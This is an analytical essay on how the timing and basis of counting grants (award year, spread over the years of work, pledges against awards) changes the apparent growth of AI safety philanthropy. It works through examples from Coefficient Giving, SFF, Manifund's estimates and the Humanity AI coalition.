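In year 2, the funder has doubled its commitments but is paying for only a third more work. In year 5, its commitments have stopped growing, yet the work it funds grows by 43%. Both columns are correct, but a reader who treats commitments as a measure of work will overestimate the field's early growth and later think it has stalled while it is still growing quickly.

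With equal thirds, the change in the spread total from one year to the next depends on only two years of commitments:

spread(t) − spread(t−1) = [C(t) − C(t−3)] / 3

C(t) is the amount committed in year t. The two years in between cancel out because they contribute equally to both totals. So the spread total rises whenever a funder commits more than it did three years earlier, even if it commits less than it did the year before.

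### When grants get longer

Suppose a recipient has a one-year grant of $10m, and the funder renews it with $36m over three years. Growth by award is 260%. The recipient's yearly funding rises from $10m to $12m, so growth by year of work is 20%. The new award is 3.6 times as large as the old one because it provides 1.2 times as much per year for three times as long. The following year there is no new award, so growth by award is −100%, while the recipient's funding is unchanged.

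Staggering the renewals reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. For example, a funder might support $100m of work a year through one-year grants, then move a third of its recipients to three-year grants each year while keeping their yearly support the same. Its commitments would go from $100m to $167m, then $133m, then back to $100m. The extra $100m committed over those two years would be for later work that the funder would have supported anyway.

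Three renewals that have come up earlier show how much this matters for real recipients:

| Recipient | Earlier support | Renewal | Increase in total amount | Increase per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | $5.6m over five years | $12.0m over five years | 2.2 times | 2.2 times |
| BlueDot | $5.0m over two years | $25.6m over three years | 5.1 times | 3.4 times |
| Epoch AI | Under $34m over four years | $68m over three years | Over 2 times | Over 2.6 times |

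BlueDot is the usual case, in which a longer term exaggerates the increase, but Epoch AI's renewal covers a shorter term than the support before it. Coefficient Giving calls the renewal "more than double" its earlier support. That compares three years of new money with four years of old money, so it understates the growth in yearly support by a quarter.

"More than double" is a minimum, and the real increase could be much larger. Longterm Wiki lists an earlier $6.9m grant to Epoch, and the 2025 award was $4.1m. If these two grants were all the support Epoch received in the previous four years, yearly support would have risen about eightfold. Epoch's plan to triple its capacity fits an increase closer to double than to eightfold, although Epoch also has other income.

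### Coefficient Giving from 2024 to 2026

Coefficient Giving committed $168m to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351m in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1bn in 2026. Counted by award year, its funding grew 109% in 2025 and would grow about 185% in 2026.

Spreading these commitments over three years also requires figures for 2022 and 2023, which Coefficient Giving doesn't give on the same basis. Assume $100m in each of those years, exactly $1bn in 2026, and equal thirds starting with the award year. The spread totals are then:

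- 2024: ($100m + $100m + $168m) / 3 = $123m
- 2025: ($100m + $168m + $351m) / 3 = $206m
- 2026: ($168m + $351m + $1,000m) / 3 = $506m

Growth is 68% in 2025 and 145% in 2026. Over the two years, commitments grow sixfold and funded work about fourfold. Other assumptions give different answers:

| Basis | Assumed for each earlier year | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Growth in 2025 | Growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
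| Award year | Not needed | $168m | $351m | $1,000m | 109% | 185% |
| Three-year grants | $50m | $89m | $190m | $506m | 112% | 167% |
| Three-year grants | $100m | $123m | $206m | $506m | 68% | 145% |
| Three-year grants | $200m | $189m | $240m | $506m | 27% | 111% |
| Two-year grants | $50m | $109m | $260m | $676m | 138% | 160% |
| Two-year grants | $100m | $134m | $260m | $676m | 94% | 160% |
| Two-year grants | $200m | $184m | $260m | $676m | 41% | 160% |
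| Three-year grants starting mid-year | $100m | $111m | $165m | $356m | 48% | 117% |

Growth in 2026 is above 100% in every row, so funded work will more than double whichever guesses about 2022 and 2023 are used, provided Coefficient Giving reaches $1bn. Growth in 2025 is much less certain. It ranges from 27% to 138%, and in two rows it exceeds the 109% growth in commitments. With a baseline of only $50m, commitments more than tripled in 2024, and that jump was still raising the spread total in 2025.

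The $50m baseline is probably too low. Barnes counted $62.1m in technical grants from Open Philanthropy for 2022, excluding evaluations, and the portfolio here also includes security and fieldbuilding. Without those two rows, spreading lowers the 2025 growth rate in every case.

The last row drops the assumption that each grant pays for a full year of work in the year of its award. If grants start in the middle of the year on average, a three-year grant gives a sixth of its money to the award year, a third to each of the next two years, and a sixth to the year after. This cuts the 2026 total from $506m to $356m. It is probably the more realistic of the two for 2026, since Coefficient Giving made about a third of the year's expected commitments in August. (This row also assumes $100m for 2021.)

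The true figures would reflect a mixture of grant lengths. Coefficient Giving made more than 200 technical safety grants in 2025, averaging less than $0.8m each, and many may have lasted a year or less. The larger the share of money in short grants, rather than in the three-year grants to large organisations, the closer the spread total would be to the award-year figures.

#### A low base year

The starting year can matter as much as the basis. Technical AI safety grants, the fastest-growing part of the portfolio, rose 241%, from $46m in 2024 to $157m in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). But starting from 2024 makes growth look faster, because of the grantmaker shortage in 2023 and 2024. The chief executive also refers to the technical team's earlier "slow start". Measured from Barnes's $62.1m for 2022, growth to 2025 averages at most 36% a year. His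 categories may not match Coefficient Giving's, but only a very large mismatch could account for the difference between 36% and 241%.

If the $46m and $157m are both part of the wider portfolio, the rest of the portfolio grew 59%, from $122m to $194m. Coefficient Giving published the technical figure for 2024 and the portfolio figure for 2025 six months apart. A compiler who compared those two figures would find growth of 663%.

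#### What 2027 could look like

If each award is spread in equal thirds over three years, awards from 2025 and 2026 guarantee $450m of the 2027 total before Coefficient Giving approves anything new. If it commits another $1bn in 2027, the total counted by award year does not grow, but the spread total rises 55%, to $784m. If it halves its commitments to $500m, the spread total still rises 22%, to $617m.

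The spread total would fall in 2027 only if commitments dropped below the $168m of 2024, a cut of more than 83%.

### Will giving in 2026 far exceed giving in 2025?

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* has predicted since July that donations in 2026 will be far higher than in 2025. Manifund's November columns add up to $566m for 2025 and $1,852m for 2026, growth of 227%. Coefficient Giving accounts for 46% of the increase and the OpenAI Foundation for 19%.

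Much of the second column consists of plans, so a stricter test is to count only what funders had already awarded or recommended by November 1. Five of the funders publish enough for this. The Coefficient Giving figure for 2026 is the total its AI and global catastrophic risks funds had listed, plus the three large grants that were missing from the database:

| Funder | All of 2025 | 2026, known by November 1 |
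|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409.3m | $526.9m |
| SFF | $34.3m | $63.1m |
| BlueDot | About $0 | $9.1m |
| Manifund | $5.9m | $7.1m |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2m | $1.5m |
| **Total** | **$450.7m** | **$607.7m** |

The 2026 total is already 35% higher than the total for all of 2025, though it covers only ten months and is incomplete. This may overstate growth. Removing Moskovitz's $29m from SFF and all of BlueDot's grants, in case Coefficient Giving's figure already includes that money, lowers growth to 26%. Leaving out the $52m that Resolution will receive only if it meets certain conditions lowers it to 15%. But two months of awards and a large backlog of unlisted grants have yet to be added.

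Spreading grants over the years they cover doesn't turn the growth into a decline either. If grants last three years, the spread total rises as long as funders commit more in 2026 than they did in 2023. McAleese counted about $76m for 2023 from Open Philanthropy and SFF, then the two main funders, and the known awards for 2026 are eight times that. Payments are harder to check because few funders publish them by year. But payments would roughly track the spread total if funders pay three-year grants in yearly instalments, or commitments if they pay everything upfront, and both of those totals are rising.

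Giving is higher in 2026 on every basis, but the size of the increase depends on funders' plans. Funders need to add $525m to the known awards for the total in Manifund's table to double, to about $1.13bn. Doubling is likely, because Coefficient Giving would supply $473m of this by reaching $1bn, and Longview would more than cover the rest by repeating the $60m it directed in 2025. Tripling is much less certain. Without the OpenAI Foundation, the 2026 total would be only 2.8 times the 2025 total, even if every other funder met its plan. Reaching three times would take about $100m of the $250m that Manifund expects from the Foundation, which hasn't named any recipients of its AI resilience grants.

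Plans can be wrong in either direction. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because some teams would be helping to start organisations that could use more money in 2027 and 2028. Six months later it was on track to almost triple its commitments, the largest increase in the field's history.

#### Growth that comes from the table

Some of the 227% growth comes from a blank cell. Astralis has no figure for 2025, so the column total counts its giving that year as zero. Astralis says it raised and deployed more than $30m in its first 18 months. If it gave $20m of that in 2025, growth in the whole table would be 216%. The effect is small here, but blank cells for a few larger funders could easily show a boom that didn't happen.

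Undated grants can be counted in different years depending on the evidence used. Schmidt Sciences lists a second group of 21 AI safety projects without an award date or a total amount. The latest year in its directory is 2025, but two universities announced their awards in March 2026, so Manifund leaves the group out of 2025. Following the directory would raise the 2025 total.

SFF's increase looks like the firmest in the table, since both figures come from published recommendations and three smaller rounds could add $6m to $12m. The main round grew 84%, from $34.3m to $63.1m. But Tallinn's share was $34.1m in 2026, almost exactly what it was when Tallinn was the only funder. All of the growth came from Moskovitz, who is also one of Coefficient Giving's main donors. By fund, SFF's giving nearly doubled. By donor, one gave the same as before through SFF, and the other gave through an additional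 channel. (Tallinn may still be giving more overall, having also offered $10m to Lightcone Commons on the condition that others matched it.)

### Comparing causes

Timing can distort comparisons between causes even more than comparisons between years, because different groups of funders tend to announce money at different stages. Coefficient Giving's published figures are a mild example, since they don't show whether its AI or biosecurity funding is growing faster. The 185% growth for AI is based on a plan for the full year, while the latest biosecurity figure covers only about eight months. Biosecurity grants were $30m in 2024, $65m in 2025 and more than $150m "so far this year" in September 2026, which is growth of at least 131% over 2025. Scaled to twelve months, the 2026 grants would reach $225m, for growth of 246%, though uneven giving makes that projection unreliable.

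#### The $500m from Humanity AI

Humanity AI is a much larger example. Ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Omidyar Network, launched it on October 14, 2025 as a five-year, $500m initiative, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) gives the same amount and period.

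The coalition works on democracy, education, culture, jobs and security. Most of this work concerns harms that AI already causes or could soon cause, such as automated lending decisions, workplace surveillance and the unlicensed use of artists' work. Security is the area closest to AI safety. A few grants deal with national security or geopolitics, but none of the grant descriptions published in February and May 2026 mentions loss of control or catastrophic risk.

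Omidyar Network's *Beth Goldberg, Leader in Public Interest Technology and Civil Society* (2026) calls the $500m a "grantmaking commitment". It is a pledge by the definitions used here because the foundations announced it before choosing most of the grants. Each foundation makes its own "aligned" grants, and a pooled fund managed by Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors makes others.

These are the amounts announced since the launch:

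| Announced | Amount | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $500m over five years | Pledge |
| February 2026 | $10m | MacArthur's aligned grants to eight named recipients |
| May 2026 | $8m | Pooled grants to 12 organisations |
| May 2026 | $10m | Money reserved for an open call |

The MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* covers the February grants. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* covers the pooled money, and its headline figure combines the $8m in awards with the $10m that had no recipients yet. Humanity AI (2026) didn't open the call for applications until September 10, and they were due on October 21.

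Awards to named recipients therefore come to $18m, or 3.6% of the pledge, about a year after the launch. The announcements don't include a figure for payments. The other nine foundations may have made aligned grants too, so the $18m is a minimum. A slow start is normal for a new coalition, and Humanity AI had no executive director until July 2026. To reach $500m on time, the partners would have to award about $120m a year for the remaining four years, unless they have already made many grants that aren't in these announcements.

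The open call will widen the gaps between the dates. Grants can last up to three years, and the fund will pay them at the start where feasible, according to Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026). If the fund awards and pays a three-year, $900,000 grant in January 2027, a compiler could count the money in 2025 as part of the pledge, in 2026 as part of the May announcement, in 2027 as an award and a payment, or across 2027, 2028 and 2029 as the work is done. MacArthur is also a partner in the pooled fund, so a compiler who adds MacArthur's own grants to the fund's should check that MacArthur's grants don't include its contribution to the pool.

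#### Humanity AI beside Coefficient Giving

Someone who set the $500m beside Coefficient Giving's $351m for 2025 might conclude that philanthropists spend more on the present harms of AI than on its catastrophic risks. The comparison sets a five-year pledge against one year of awards. Matching the periods and stages reverses the result:

| Basis | Humanity AI | Coefficient Giving's AI safety work | Ratio |
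|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year pledge against 2025 commitments | $500m | $351m | 1.4 to 1 |
| Yearly average of the pledge against the 2026 spread total | $100m | $506m | 1 to 5 |
| Yearly average of the pledge against planned 2026 commitments | $100m | $1,000m | 1 to 10 |
| Awards known for 2026 | $18m | $481m | 1 to 27 |

(The $481m is what Coefficient Giving's AI fund had listed for 2026 plus the three missing grants. It leaves out the fund for other catastrophic risks.)

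The last row is the only one that uses the same stage and year for both, and it is the best measure of what each has decided so far. It is unfair to Humanity AI as a guide to the next few years, because it compares the coalition's first year with an established funder's busiest year. The ratio of 1 to 5 is a fairer guide, though it assumes the ten foundations keep their pledge and spread the money evenly.

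None of these ratios covers all the funding for the two causes. Ford, MacArthur and the others funded work on technology and society before they formed the coalition, and may continue to do so outside it. Governments and universities also pay for research on discrimination, privacy and employment. The table leaves out every AI safety funder except one. It supports a claim about Humanity AI and Coefficient Giving, but only a tentative one about spending on present harms and catastrophic risks.

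Growth rates for Humanity AI depend even more on how the money is counted. Recording the full pledge when the foundations announced it gives $500m in 2025 and nothing in 2026, a fall of 100%. Spreading it evenly over five years from the launch gives about $21m in 2025 and $100m in 2026, an increase of 380%. Counting named awards by announcement date gives zero in 2025 and $18m in 2026, so the growth rate is undefined.

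The pledge can also change the apparent growth of AI philanthropy as a whole. The total grows by 227% between Manifund's two columns. If a compiler adds Humanity AI, counting the full $500m pledge in 2025 and the $18m of named awards in 2026, the totals become $1,066m and $1,870m, and growth drops to 75%. Spreading the pledge evenly instead gives $587m and $1,952m, or growth of 233%.
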